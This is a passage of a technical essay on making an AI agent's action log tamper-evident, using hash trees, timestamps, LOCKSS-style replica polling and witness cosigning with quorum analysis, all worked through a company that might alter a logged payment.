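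An operator can also delete old data from a sealed log. Crosby and Wallach use the same kind of marks to prove that an operator deleted only entries that a retention policy no longer covers. *aiAuthZ* erases the encrypted contents of old entries but keeps their hashes and adds an entry recording the erasure, so the chain still verifies.

A tree is still no harder to forge than a chain. An operator who changes one entry among a million has to compute only 21 new hashes to rebuild a tree, but might have to recompute hundreds of thousands in a chain. Zhang says his design does not prevent someone with full control of the machine from stopping the software, editing the stored entries and rebuilding the tree. Bindschaedler and colleagues use both structures, chaining the entries and then summarising them in batches with trees, and they too send the result outside the operator's systems.

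If a log has to last for decades, the hash function that seals it may be broken in that time. Crosby and Wallach used SHA-1, which was common then. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019) reports that researchers broke SHA-1 in 2017 by demonstrating a practical way to produce two different files with the same hash, and predicts that SHA-256 will eventually fail too. An operator should therefore reseal an old log with a newer hash function before the original function fails, and give the new checkpoint to the same outside parties.

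### Write-once storage

Schneier and Kelsey say that preventing deletions, rather than just revealing them, requires a medium that a computer cannot rewrite, such as a write-once disc or a paper printout. They mention Cliff Stoll, who attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose. The modern equivalent is a cloud storage service that blocks overwriting or deleting a file before a set date. *aiAuthZ* suggests storing the head of its chain in such a service.

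A tree suits such storage because the software can write each finished hash once and never has to change it. For example, h1234 is final as soon as entry 4 is in the log, because later entries go elsewhere in the tree.

Unlike a hash, write-once storage keeps the original entries readable. It also stops an intruder who controls the logging software but has no physical access to the disc from altering them. An outsider still has to trust whoever keeps the disc. The company could write a second disc on which entry 5 reads 480, destroy the first, and present the second as the original. The second disc would be as unalterable as the first, and an outsider could not tell from either one whether another had been written.

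If an independent cloud provider enforces the lock, the company can't swap the file unnoticed, but outsiders have to trust the provider to enforce the lock and report the file's date correctly. They also have to trust the equipment. Crosby and Wallach object to write-only appliances because these are secure only if they work correctly.

### Trusted timestamps

A trusted timestamping service receives only a hash, not the log, so the company can use one without disclosing its purchases. The service adds the time and signs both. The signed timestamp proves that data with that hash existed no later than the stated time. If the company gets a timestamp for its root every evening, then changes entry 5 several weeks later, any timestamp it gets for the new root will carry the later date. An auditor who requires a timestamp from the evening of the payment will find that the only genuine one does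 not match the altered log.

Outsiders have to trust the timestamping service to keep its clock right, protect its key and refuse to backdate a signature for a paying customer. Brömme lists such services among several ways to anchor a hash outside the operator's systems, each with different trust assumptions. An older remedy for dishonest dating, described by Crosby and Wallach, is to publish the latest root in a newspaper at regular intervals. Nobody can recall every printed copy, so readers no longer depend on one service's honesty. Some recent designs write the hash to a blockchain for a similar reason.

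Even an honest service will usually sign any hash it receives without checking whether the new log extends the old one. On the evening of the payment, the company could prepare one log with 4,800 and another with 480, obtain a timestamp for each, and decide later which to show. To rule this out, someone has to see every root the company submits, or at least insist that it commit to one.

### Why a checkpoint has to leave the operator

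Suppose an auditor receives the eight entries today, with a chain, a tree and valid signatures, and entry 5 reads 480. If nobody outside the company has any earlier trace of the log, the auditor can't tell whether the entry always read 480 or the company changed it this morning and resealed the log. A longer key or a better tree would not help, because the company would run that software too.

A single earlier checkpoint held by someone else is enough to distinguish the two cases. It contains only the number of entries and the root, but to match it the company would have to find a different set of eight entries with the same root. The number also shows whether entries are missing from the end of the log. Help Net Security describes the same remedy for Halo-record, and adds that if an operator stores these numbers itself, they are proof only to the operator, not to its customers.

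The outside party must also check the log against the checkpoints it stores. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* has each reader of a log keep the latest checkpoint it has accepted and reject a newer one unless a consistency proof connects them. Crosby and Wallach warn that an operator who knows that nobody will ever check a certain checkpoint can tamper freely with the entries it covers. They therefore have everyone who receives a checkpoint pass it on to auditors immediately, before the operator can persuade the recipient to forget it, and they assume that at least one auditor is honest. Sharing checkpoints also helps to expose a split view, in which two readers hold valid checkpoints for different logs.

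The company also has to send out the checkpoint before an entry is altered. If it sends its first one after altering entry 5, every later proof will match the altered entry, which gives the payment as 480 euros.

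## Keeping full copies with several custodians and comparing them

If several custodians hold full copies of the log, they can compare them and restore an altered entry, which a checkpoint alone does not allow. The most developed system of this kind is LOCKSS (Lots of Copies Keep Stuff Safe), which began at Stanford University's library in 1998 to preserve academic journals.

Libraries faced a problem like the auditor's when journals moved to the web. A publisher who wanted to alter a printed article had to find every library's copy, but online, libraries read the publisher's copy, which the publisher could change for everyone at once. Rosenthal (2025), in *Paul Evan Peters Award Lecture*, recounts how he and his co-founder, Vicky Reich, tried to recreate the advantages of paper. In their system, each library keeps its own copy on a cheap computer, and the computers compare copies over the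 internet and repair damaged ones.

LOCKSS's *Preservation Principles* rejects the alternative of checking every copy against one master list of correct hashes, because anyone who corrupts the list can undermine every copy, however widely the archive has spread them.

### How a poll works

The designers call each comparison a poll. Maniatis, Rosenthal and colleagues (2003), in *Preserving Peer Replicas By Rate-Limited Sampled Voting*, describe a version in which a library calls a poll about every three months on each item it holds, usually one year of a journal. A poll goes as follows:

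1. The library's software picks 20 other libraries at random from its contact list and sends each a fresh random number. Each one replies with a random number of its own.
2. Each voter joins the two numbers to its copy of the item, hashes the result and returns the hash as its vote.
3. The polling library computes the same hash from its own copy. If the two match, the vote agrees with it.
4. Once it has at least 10 valid votes, it counts them.

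To hash a copy together with a new random number, its holder has to read the copy again. Rosenthal (2019), in *Auditing The Integrity Of Multiple Replicas*, explains that a plain hash would prove little, because the holder could have computed and saved it years ago and since lost the content. The custodian of an AI log could do the same with an old root hash, so it should sometimes have to hash the entries themselves with a number it has never seen before. Even this doesn't prove that the entries are on the custodian's own disk, because it could pass the number to an accomplice who still has a copy.

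The count has three possible outcomes. At most three votes may go against an overwhelming majority.

| Valid votes | Damaged copy: repair it | Unclear: raise an alarm | Good copy: end the poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0–3 agree | 4–6 agree | 7–10 agree |
| 20 | 0–3 agree | 4–16 agree | 17–20 agree |

To repair its copy, the library fetches one from a randomly chosen voter who disagreed with it. The software checks that the new copy matches that voter's vote, then counts the votes again. A voter supplies a copy only if the library agreed with it in an earlier poll, which proves that the library once had the same content. Without this rule, anyone could get a journal for free by claiming that their copy was damaged. Custodians of a confidential purchasing log would need the rule for the same reason.

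When the software raises an alarm, staff contact the other libraries, examine how the copies differ and look for the cause. The software also raises an alarm if it goes a long time without collecting 10 votes, since someone may be blocking the polls.

LOCKSS's *Frequently Asked Questions* recommends at least four copies. If there are only two and they differ, nobody can tell from the copies which is damaged. A third copy makes a majority possible, and a fourth allows for one being offline.

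### Why tampering tends to produce close votes

Accidental damage is different in every copy, because failing disks garble different bytes. The vote on a library's copy is therefore lopsided, since almost all the other libraries' copies will match it if it is good and differ from it if it is damaged.

An attacker who wants readers to believe a false version has to put it in many copies, and those copies will agree with each other. This takes time, because a poll can change only the copy of the library that called it. At some point, then, a substantial share of libraries will have each version. Suppose every library votes with the copy it holds, and a library with a good copy receives 20 votes. The chance of an alarm is about 2% if 5% of all copies contain the same alteration, and about 89% if 30% do.

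A careful attacker will therefore have the libraries it controls vote for the altered copy only in some polls. Maniatis and colleagues assume that these libraries vote for the original until they hold an overwhelming majority in a poll, meaning at least 7 of 10 votes or 17 of 20. Then they all vote for the altered copy, and the polling library concludes that its own good copy is damaged and replaces it.

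Polls in which the attacker controls at least seven of the 10 voters are rare unless the attacker dominates the polling library's contact list. If the attacker controls a third of the list and voters are chosen from it at random, this happens in about 2% of polls. If the attacker controls half the list, it happens in 17%. Voters also suggest new contacts to the polling library, and the attacker's libraries suggest one another.

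LOCKSS makes this slow in several ways. A newly suggested library must cast a correct vote before its votes start to count. After each successful poll, a library's software removes the voters it relied on from its list and adds a few "friends", which are libraries chosen by the library's own staff. Honest libraries that the attacker has fooled into holding false copies can also reveal the attack, because they unknowingly use those copies to vote in every later poll, even when the attacker would prefer them to use the original.

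### The CLOCKSS network

The largest working example is CLOCKSS, an archive that libraries and publishers run together. It contains 65 million journal articles and 586,900 books, according to its *Preserving Scholarship for Future Generations*. Its *Archive Nodes* lists 12 computers at 11 institutions. Two are at Stanford, four are elsewhere in the United States, and Australia, Canada, Germany, Italy, Japan and Scotland have one each. Every computer is meant to hold the whole archive.

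Unlike the original LOCKSS network, CLOCKSS is closed. As CLOCKSS's *Box Operations* explains, two computers must check each other's certificates before they can exchange votes. This stops an attacker from inventing participants, so CLOCKSS leaves out the defences against fake ones. The custodians of an AI log would probably form a closed group too, because the operator has to know who receives its entries.

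CLOCKSS reports that each computer polls the others on each item about once every 100 days. With 12 computers, one of them checks its copy of any given item about every eight days. Over 59 days of measurements, the network completed more than 40,000 polls, and the overwhelming majority ended in complete agreement. CLOCKSS thinks the exceptions probably came from computers that were still collecting the content. These figures show that routine comparison works on a large archive without constant disputes, but they don't show whether the polls would detect an attack, because none was known to have occurred.

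The LOCKSS team demonstrated a repair to outside auditors using five test computers. The team damaged a file on one computer, and when the software compared the five copies by vote, the damaged copy lost four to one. The software then fetched a good copy and repeated the vote, and all five copies matched.

Staff at each institution can access only that institution's computer. CLOCKSS's *Threats and Mitigations* therefore treats an insider at one institution as a threat to one copy, and says polls should repair any damage unless a majority of the computers are compromised. An insider on the LOCKSS team could threaten more than one copy, because the team supplies the software for all 12 computers.

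Full copies have proved useful when an original disappeared. The chemistry journal *Heterocycles* stopped publishing in 2023 after 50 years, and its contents vanished from the publisher's website. In June 2024, Stanford and the University of Edinburgh put all 106 volumes online from their CLOCKSS copies.

The original, open network did less well. In *Talk for Stanford's EE 292J*, Rosenthal (2026) says that LOCKSS is still running after nearly 28 years but is now mostly a centralised system that publishers control. He blames economics rather than technology, because many independent copies cost more to maintain and coordinate than a few central ones. Publishers now provide 70% of CLOCKSS's income. The purchasing company's seven custodians would also need funding, and the obvious source is the company whose log they are supposed to check.

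### Simulated attacks on 1,000 libraries

Maniatis and colleagues tested the 2003 design by simulating 1,000 libraries, each with a copy of the same item. Polls followed the rules described above, with 20 invitations, at least 10 votes and at most three dissenters. An attacker took over between 1% and 40% of the libraries at the start. It had unlimited computing power and knew all the settings. It spent up to 20 simulated years behaving well while filling contact lists, then up to 10 years attacking.

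The researchers called the damage irrecoverable once more than half of all libraries either belonged to the attacker or had the altered copy. The results depended on how quickly libraries renewed their contact lists by adding friends. At the fastest setting, friends added after each poll could make up 10% of the list.

| Libraries the attacker took over at the start | Result at the fastest renewal setting |
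|---|---|
| Up to 34% | No irrecoverable damage in any run |
| 35% to 40% | Irrecoverable damage in at most 12% of runs |

Slower renewal helped the attacker considerably. At 4% renewal, an attacker who started with more than about 23% of the libraries could do irrecoverable damage. At the slowest settings, an attacker who started with 40% had only a 37% chance of being caught in time.

Small attackers made little progress. One that started with 8% of the libraries needed more than 16 years to fill 40% of the average contact list, and then altered a further 0.8% of the copies in another year of attacking. The attacks that never set off an alarm altered very few copies. They included 32% of those that began when the attacker held 40% of the contact lists. Every attack that began when the attacker held 55% or more set off an alarm.

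The 34% figure is less reassuring for a reader who consults only one library. In the worst case, the attack raised the chance of finding an altered copy by only 2.7 percentage points, but this was in addition to the 34% of libraries the attacker controlled from the start. Polls protect the copies at the other libraries, but they can't make a dishonest library show readers the correct copy.

False alarms were rare. In simulations without an attacker, the researchers gave each library undetected disk damage once every five years on average. In the worst case, an alarm occurred somewhere in the network every 44 days, or about once every 120 years per library. Real damage was much less common than in the simulations. In over 200 machine-years of trials, the researchers saw such errors affect polls on only one computer.

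Several assumptions limit how far these results apply to a real network. The simulated attacker controlled the same libraries throughout, whereas real intruders gain and lose control as people find and fix software flaws. The simulation left out an attacker who intercepts messages between two honest libraries. Maniatis and colleagues had not shown that their attacker used the best possible strategy, and had not yet checked the simulator against a working network. They also assumed that libraries would run several independently written programs. In practice, nearly all ended up running the same one, so a single flaw could expose most of them at once.

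The percentages also don't carry over to seven custodians. In the simulations, an attacker who controlled a third of the libraries could rarely win a poll, because each poll drew a small random sample from a large population. With only seven custodians, everyone knows in advance who will vote.

### Preventing the comparison

An attacker who can't win a poll may be able to prevent polls, so that damage builds up unrepaired. The 2003 design was vulnerable to this. *Attrition Defenses for a Peer-to-Peer Digital Preservation System* (Giuli, Maniatis and colleagues, 2005) reports that about 50 hostile computers could keep 1,000 libraries from checking their copies, mostly by wasting the libraries' time with pointless requests.

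Their revised design makes such requests expensive and easy to ignore:

- Each library calls polls at a fixed rate, whatever the others do. For each item, it considers at most one invitation a day from libraries that it doesn't know or that owe it votes.
- Anyone who requests a vote must first complete a computation that costs more than the work they are asking for.
- The polling library collects votes one at a time over the whole polling period, so it doesn't need 10 voters to be free at the same moment.

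Giuli and colleagues simulated 100 libraries, each holding up to 600 items, over two years. They measured the average share of copies that were damaged at any given time.

| Attack | Damaged copies, 600 items per library |
|---|---|
| None | 0.052% |
| Unlimited requests that follow the rules | 0.062% |
| All libraries cut off for 180 days at a time, with 30-day breaks | 0.35% |

The unlimited requests made each successful poll take about 2.5 times as much computation, so libraries need spare computing capacity. Cutting network connections did more harm, but the attacker had to keep it up for months against most of the libraries. The fixed polling rate also slows recovery, so a library that loses its whole collection may need several polling periods to restore it.

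Seven custodians who know each other can refuse requests from strangers, but they are more exposed to outages, because disconnecting a few of them can leave too few votes for a decision. If that happened just after someone altered entry 5, the alteration could go unnoticed until the disconnected custodians returned. The custodians should therefore investigate repeated failures to complete a poll, as LOCKSS does, rather than assume the network is slow.

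### Seven copies of the purchasing log

Suppose the company sent its log to all seven custodians on the day of the payment, so each copy of entry 5 originally read 4,800. Seven custodians are too few for random samples of 20, so each one polls the other six. Giuli and colleagues give 80% as an example of an overwhelming majority, which here means at least five of the six votes. The table shows what happens if some copies now read 480 and every custodian votes with the copy it has.

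| Altered copies | A custodian with 4,800 calls a poll | A custodian with 480 calls a poll |
|---|---|---|
| One | 5 agree, 1 disagrees: no action | 0 agree, 6 disagree: it restores 4,800 |
| Three | 3 agree, 3 disagree: alarm | 2 agree, 4 disagree: alarm |
| Five | 1 agrees, 5 disagree: it replaces 4,800 with 480 | 4 agree, 2 disagree: alarm |

If only one copy has been altered, the software restores the right amount without involving anyone. This suits a library, which only needs its journal back, but an auditor loses evidence that someone interfered with that custodian's copy, because the repair overwrites the altered entry. Custodians of an AI log should save the old version before any repair and report the difference, even when the vote is unanimous.

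The LOCKSS rule works best when three copies have been altered, because the poll raises an alarm no matter who calls it. Investigators can then ask each custodian when its copy last changed and look for an earlier checkpoint.

With five altered copies, the result depends on which custodian polls first. If a custodian with an altered copy polls first, there is an alarm. If one of the two custodians with the original polls first, it loses by five votes to one and overwrites its correct entry with the false one. Six copies now read 480, and any custodian holding one will find five others that agree. The last custodian with the original will lose by six votes to none, so the false amount spreads to every copy without an alarm. If the polling order is random, this happens two times in seven. If the five custodians are working together, they will ignore their own alarms, and it happens every time.

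This is a good reason not to let software overwrite a log entry based on a vote, though whether a majority should ever decide which copy is correct is a larger question. LOCKSS relied mostly on votes because publishers did not sign their journals. The purchasing company signs its checkpoints, so if a custodian secretly changes 4,800 to 480, the altered copy won't match any signed checkpoint. The other custodians can reject it without counting votes. To get the false amount accepted, the custodian needs the company to sign a new checkpoint for the altered log, so conspiracies that include the company are the most dangerous.

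### How many copies a reader should check

Three colluding custodians could keep both the original and the altered copy, use the original in every poll, and show 480 to anyone who asks about the payment. The polls would end in complete agreement, and only a reader who asked several custodians for the entry would discover the difference.

There are 35 ways to choose three of the seven custodians. If three custodians collude, only one of those 35 groups consists entirely of colluders, so a reader who picks three at random has a 1 in 35 chance (about 3%) of seeing only the altered version. The same method gives the probabilities for the other cases.

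| Copies that read 480 | Reader sees only 4,800 | Reader sees both amounts | Reader sees only 480 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 20 in 35 | 15 in 35 | Never |
| Three | 4 in 35 | 30 in 35 | 1 in 35 |
| Five | Never | 25 in 35 | 10 in 35 |

A reader's chance of being deceived falls quickly as they ask more custodians. If three of the seven custodians collude, a reader who asks one is deceived 3 times in 7, a reader who asks two is deceived 1 time in 7, and a reader who asks four always finds at least one original. A reader who sees both amounts at least knows there is something to investigate.

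These odds hold only if the reader chooses custodians at random. If the company recommends three, it can recommend the three that collude. The reader also needs a list of all seven from a source other than the company, and must contact custodians directly, because whoever runs a website that gathers their answers could replace those answers.

### A log that grows every second

A year's issues of a journal stop changing when the year ends, but an active agent's log keeps growing. Suppose the log gains one entry per second, and the custodians receive entries with different delays. At noon one custodian has 1,000,000 entries, another has 999,997 and another has 999,940. All the copies are intact, but hashing each in full gives a different result. If all seven custodians were at different points, each would lose every poll unanimously and try to repair an undamaged copy.

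The custodians should therefore agree on an entry number and hash the log only up to that entry. If they choose 999,900, all three copies in the example should produce the same hash, whatever came later. In the purchasing log, a custodian with eight entries and one with six can compare the first six, which include the payment. This works because the log is append-only. Rosenthal points out that copies are much harder to audit when people can legitimately edit the data.

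If the custodians always compare only as many entries as the shortest copy contains, a dishonest custodian can claim to have received only four entries, and the comparison will never reach entry 5. It is safer to fix a rule in advance, for example that every poll covers all entries more than 10 minutes old. A custodian who doesn't have all of those entries yet should count as late rather than as disagreeing, and one who is late several times in a row should have to explain why.

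Custodians can conveniently use the entry count in a signed checkpoint, each computing the root hash for that many entries from its own copy and comparing it with the signed one. They can do this every few minutes with little computation, because they can update the root as entries arrive. They also need the slower kind of poll, with fresh random numbers, to check that everyone still has the old entries. One entry per second adds up to about 31.5 million a year, or roughly 32 gigabytes if each takes a kilobyte. The custodians can divide the log into days and poll on a random selection to avoid reading all of it every time, much as LOCKSS polls on one year of one journal at a time.

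When two copies differ, custodians can use the tree of hashes to find where. In the purchasing log, two custodians with different roots would first compare h1234 and find that it matches, so the difference must be in entries 5 to 8. They would then find that h56 differs and that h5 differs, which locates the difference at entry 5. Custodians can find one altered entry among a million with about 20 such comparisons, without sending each other the log.

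A custodian that has been offline may receive altered entries when it catches up. Suppose it missed the day of the payment and asks the company for the missing entries a month later, after the company has changed entry 5. It will receive 480, while the other six have 4,800. Under LOCKSS's rule, the custodian would treat its copy as damaged and repair it. But if the late copy came with a checkpoint that the company signed, it proves that the company has signed two conflicting versions of its log, and the custodian should keep both versions.

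Comparison can't protect entries that the company has not yet sent to the custodians. With a 10-minute rule, a custodian could also alter its own copy of a recent entry, and several minutes could pass before that copy was compared with the others.

Full copies also let every custodian read the company's prompts, prices and payments. The company could encrypt each entry once and send everyone the same encrypted version, which the custodians could compare without reading it. If it encrypted each copy differently, as some cloud storage schemes do, ordinary hashes would differ even when all the copies were intact. Rosenthal notes that archives generally avoid encryption because losing the key would make every copy useless. In a dispute, the company would also have a motive to lose the key, so somebody else should have it too.

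A LOCKSS team presentation published by the Coalition for Networked Information (CNI, 2019) proposes making many copies of an archive's hashes instead of its contents, and running the usual polls and repairs on the hashes. Each participant would then need very little storage, but at least one party would still have to keep the entries themselves so that a damaged log could be restored.

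## Using outside witnesses that store only fingerprints of the log

A witness stores only checkpoints, so unlike a custodian it needs little space and can't read the company's prompts and prices. It can't restore an altered entry, but several witnesses together can prevent the company from showing different logs to different people. Suppose all seven outside parties are witnesses.

### Two versions that both verify

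On the day of the payment, the company prepares two logs that are identical except for entry 5, which reads 4,800 in one and 480 in the other. The company signs a checkpoint for each, then sends the first log to its auditor and the second to a regulator.

| | What the auditor gets | What the regulator gets |
|---|---|---|
| Entry 5 | 4,800 euros | 480 euros |
| Inclusion proof | h6, h78, h1234 | h6, h78, h1234 |
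| Root computed from these | Root A | Root B |
| Root in the signed checkpoint | Root A | Root B |
| Result | Verifies | Verifies |

Even the inclusion proofs are the same, because their three hashes cover the seven entries that the logs share. The company can keep up this split view for years by adding an entry for each new agent action to both logs and sending each reader a consistency proof that starts from the checkpoint that reader already has.

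Neither reader can detect this alone. The regulator would have received the same data if the company had kept only one log and the payment really had been 480 euros.

The company may not be responsible for a false log. Syta, Tamas and colleagues (2015), in *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning*, point out that anyone who steals a log's signing key can show a false log to one chosen victim. The operator's own log stays correct, and the operator doesn't learn about the false one.

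### Readers comparing checkpoints

If the auditor and the regulator exchange checkpoints, which engineers call gossip, they will find two that cover eight entries, have different roots and carry the company's signature. They can show this pair to anyone as evidence, and they don't have to reveal any entries to each other to get it. If one checkpoint covers eight entries and the other nine, they can ask the company for a consistency proof between the two, which it won't be able to produce.

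Gossip takes few resources and anyone can join in, but it often comes too late. The regulator may close its inquiry months before it hears from the auditor, or it may never hear at all. Readers also have to reach each other, and an attacker who controls a reader's internet connection can block the exchange. Syta and colleagues note that this has happened to web users whose provider was compromised.

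Some readers can't gossip. Dahlberg's *Follow up from weekly meet* gives the example of the iPhone in the San Bernardino dispute between Apple and the FBI. A public log of Apple's software updates could have revealed a special update made for that phone, but the phone was isolated, so it could not have compared its version of the log with anyone else's. It would have needed evidence that arrived with the update.

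### Signing before anyone accepts the log

Syta and colleagues propose supplying that evidence in advance. The company sends every new checkpoint to its witnesses, and readers reject any checkpoint that too few witnesses have signed. To deceive the regulator, the company must now get enough witnesses to sign the version that reads 480. Unless enough of them are dishonest, it has to show the false version to honest witnesses and risk exposure.

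Their protocol, CoSi, combines the witnesses' signatures into a single short one. It uses a public value G whose powers are easy to compute but, as far as anyone knows, impractical to reverse. Each witness i has a secret key xi and publishes Xi = G^xi. A round for a checkpoint S has four phases:

1. The company announces the round. It can send S now or in phase 3.
2. Each witness picks a new random secret vi and returns Vi = G^vi. The company multiplies the seven results to get V.
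3. The company computes a challenge, c = hash(V, S), and sends it to the witnesses.
4. Each witness checks S and, if it finds no fault, returns ri = vi − c·xi. The company adds up the seven responses to get r.

The collective signature is the pair (c, r). A reader multiplies the witnesses' public keys to get X and then computes G^r · X^c. In the exponent, r contributes the sum of the vi minus c times the sum of the xi, and X^c adds that last part back. The result is V, so hashing it with S must give c again. If a witness withholds its response, nobody else can compute it without that witness's secret key. (The company signs in the same way, which these formulas leave out.)

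If a witness is offline, the company repeats the round without it and records its absence in the signature. The reader then leaves that witness's key out of X and decides whether the remaining signatures are enough. Each witness must prove at the start that it knows its own secret key. Otherwise a dishonest witness could choose a public key that cancels another witness's key in the product, and produce signatures that falsely appear to include that other witness.

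CoSi passes messages along a tree of witnesses to avoid contacting each one directly. In tests with simulated network delays of 200 milliseconds, 8,000 witnesses signed a statement in about two seconds. Collecting separate signatures became impractical beyond about 256 witnesses. A company with seven witnesses can attach seven separate signatures, and current public witnesses also sign separately.

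The witnesses' common specification, *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, sets out what each one checks. Suppose a witness last signed a checkpoint for six entries and the company now has eight. The company sends it the old entry count, six, along with the new checkpoint and a consistency proof from six entries to eight. The witness verifies the company's signature, confirms that the last checkpoint it signed covered six entries, and checks the proof. It then stores the new checkpoint and returns a timestamped signature.

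If the company had altered entry 5 after the witness signed the six-entry checkpoint, the proof would fail and the witness would refuse to sign the new checkpoint. The witness would also refuse to sign a second eight-entry checkpoint with a different root. It may keep the failed request, since the company's signature on it could be evidence of misconduct.

The witness has to compare and store each new checkpoint in one indivisible step. Otherwise the company could send both versions at once, and the witness might compare each with the old six-entry checkpoint and sign both. The witness must also save the new checkpoint before it replies, so that a crash can't erase its record of what it just signed.

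### How many signatures a reader should require

If the company changes entry 5 after all seven witnesses have signed, every honest witness will reject the changed log. But a company that plans the split view from the start can send the 4,800 version to some witnesses and the 480 version to others. Each honest witness will sign the version it receives, because it has seen no other. According to Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, one witness is enough to show that a log only grows, but several are needed to show that everyone sees the same log.

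The quorum is the number of signatures a reader requires. It has to be high enough that two conflicting checkpoints cannot both reach it. Two checkpoints conflict if neither one's log extends the other's. Let n be the number of witnesses, f the number that may dishonestly sign both conflicting checkpoints, and k the quorum.

- The n − f honest witnesses sign at most one version each, so they supply at most n − f signatures in total.
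- The f dishonest witnesses sign both versions, so they supply at most 2f.
- The two versions can therefore collect at most (n − f) + 2f = n + f signatures between them.
- For both to reach the quorum, they need 2k.

A split view is therefore impossible when 2k is greater than n + f. With seven witnesses, two of them dishonest, n + f is nine, so k must be at least five.

With seven witnesses, a simple majority of four is too low. The company could send one version of the log to three honest witnesses and a different version to the other three. One dishonest witness could then sign both, giving each version four signatures. The table shows how the quorum changes the result for seven witnesses when the company is dishonest.

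| Quorum | Dishonest witnesses needed for a split view | Witnesses that can be missing |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 7 | 7 | 0 |

Raising the quorum makes deception harder but gives each witness more power to stop the log. If two of seven witnesses are dishonest, they can block every checkpoint under a quorum of six by refusing to sign, but under a quorum of five the honest witnesses can approve checkpoints without them. A log can be protected against both deception and blocking only if the number of witnesses, n, is greater than 3f, where f is the number of dishonest witnesses. The same limit applies when machines vote on which record is right. Syta and colleagues see large groups of witnesses as a way to tolerate a large f. With more than 3,000 witnesses, as many as 1,000 could collude and still be unable to create a split view.

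Readers can use different quorums, but the number of signatures the auditor requires and the number the regulator requires must add up to more than n + f, where n is the number of witnesses and f is the number that might sign both versions of the log. Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* describes a log whose ordinary users accept three signatures out of 10, perhaps because they can't wait for slow witnesses. The log's monitors then need at least eight signatures, since three and eight make 11, which is just enough if all 10 witnesses are honest. If one witness might sign both versions, the monitors need nine.

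Valsorda's example is a directory of encryption keys that accepts a checkpoint signed by two of three witnesses. This arrangement cannot withstand even one dishonest witness, because when f is one, 2k and n + f are both four and the inequality fails. One of the three witnesses belongs to Geomys, Valsorda's organisation, which also runs the directory. Geomys could therefore, in principle, show one version to Google's witness and another to the witness of the VPN company Mullvad, and sign both itself. That is tolerable in a demonstration, but a company should never count its own witness towards the quorum.

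### What a witness does not check

A witness never sees entry 5, so it would sign a log that recorded the payment as 480 from the start or omitted it. Transparency.dev gives the example of a log of firmware, the software built into devices. Witnesses of that log cannot tell whether the firmware listed in it is legitimate.

*The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* (Mih, 2026), an internet draft from August, applies witnesses to private logs, including logs of receipts from AI agents. The entries stay with the company and only checkpoints leave it, so a witness learns only how many entries there are and how often the company issues checkpoints. Anyone who wants to verify an entry must get it from the company or from someone else who has a copy. If the company refuses and nobody else has a copy, the witnesses' signatures prove only that an entry existed.

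Witnesses also can't tell whether the company has another log. It could register two logs under different names and keys, record the payment as 4,800 in one and 480 in the other, and get seven honest signatures for each. Mih leaves it to other arrangements to tie a log to an accountable party. The company's contracts could name the log and its public key, so that the auditor and the regulator know which log counts.

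Witnesses do not protect entries newer than the latest signed checkpoint. Mih's draft would have the company declare the longest interval between checkpoints, so that a witness can treat a missing checkpoint as a warning.

A genuine but old checkpoint can also mislead a reader. The company could give the regulator the checkpoint from when the log had four entries. Its seven signatures would be valid, and no witness would have signed anything false, but the regulator would see an approval and no payment. Valsorda's directory originally had this weakness, which was fixed by checking the time on the witnesses' signatures. The regulator should likewise reject any checkpoint whose signatures are older than the declared interval.

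Under Mih's draft, a timestamp that a service gives without a consistency check doesn't count as evidence that the log only grew. The draft also recommends that witnesses keep every checkpoint they receive, but *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* only requires them to keep the latest. Under that weaker rule, a witness may be unable to produce a checkpoint years later, so the auditor and the supplier should save the signed checkpoints they rely on.

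### Public witnesses in 2026

A company can find witnesses through the Witness Network, an open project that lists logs that need signatures. Participating witnesses pick up new logs from the list automatically. Valsorda got his directory's log onto the list for testing by submitting three lines of text, and collecting the signatures added less than a second to each checkpoint.

These witnesses were still not ready for serious use in 2026:

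- Google was running one witness for development and one for staging, the last stage of testing before full service. In April its production witness was still in preparation, and it invited organisations that wanted a service guarantee to get in touch.
- IPng Networks, a small network operator, had a testing and a staging witness in late November. IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* describes its production witness as under construction, with no launch date. The staging witness has handled 600 requests per second and 50,000 logs in load tests, and IPng has promised to support it until December 2029.
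- Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* warns that its witness has a fair chance of running into bugs, and that a failure won't page anyone.

Google's team has also placed 15 small devices called ArmoredWitnesses with trusted people. Their hardware is open, and outsiders can check their software. However, as Transparency.dev acknowledges, all 15 depend on the reputation of one operator, so they don't count as 15 independent witnesses.

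The specification also doesn't yet define how people who monitor a log should obtain the extra signatures they may need. For now, the purchasing company could use public witnesses for a trial, but for a log that might be used to settle a dispute, it would be safer to have named organisations agree in writing to run witnesses and keep old checkpoints.

Cosigning may soon be tested on a much larger scale, in web certificates. IETF's *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), a July draft from the internet standards body, would put each website certificate in a log and attach signatures from outside cosigners to it. A cosigner could be a witness or keep a full mirror of the log. *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) sets out Google's plan to invite experienced log operators to start issuing such certificates in early 2027, finalise the rules for other issuers soon after, and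 begin admitting those issuers in the third quarter. New issuers might first have to show that they can run a mirror reliably.

### How certificate logs fail

Certificate Transparency has a long public record. When an authority issues a certificate for a website, browsers generally expect proof that the authority sent it to several public logs. The website's owner can search those logs for certificates it never requested. Monitors download the entries and recompute the roots, so the system depends more on people examining whole logs than on witnesses signing checkpoints.

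Ayer, in *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, counted 23 failures between 2016 and 2025. Sixteen were fatal to the log.

| What went wrong | Failures | Fatal |
|---|---|---|
| The log never added a certificate for which it had issued a receipt | 6 | 6 |
| The log added certificates later than the rules allow | 5 | 0 |
| The log was unavailable for days | 5 | 3 |
| The log signed inconsistent tree heads (conflicting checkpoints) | 4 | 4 |
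| The log lost data | 1 | 1 |
| An entry was inconsistent | 1 | 1 |
| Someone compromised the signing key | 1 | 1 |

Ayer traces the four cases of conflicting checkpoints to ordinary mistakes, though from outside they would have looked much like split views. In 2016 an operator reused a real log's key for a test log, in 2017 another mishandled a database recovery, and in 2020 an operator connected a test log to the live system and ruined two logs. He attributes only one of the 23 failures to a security compromise.

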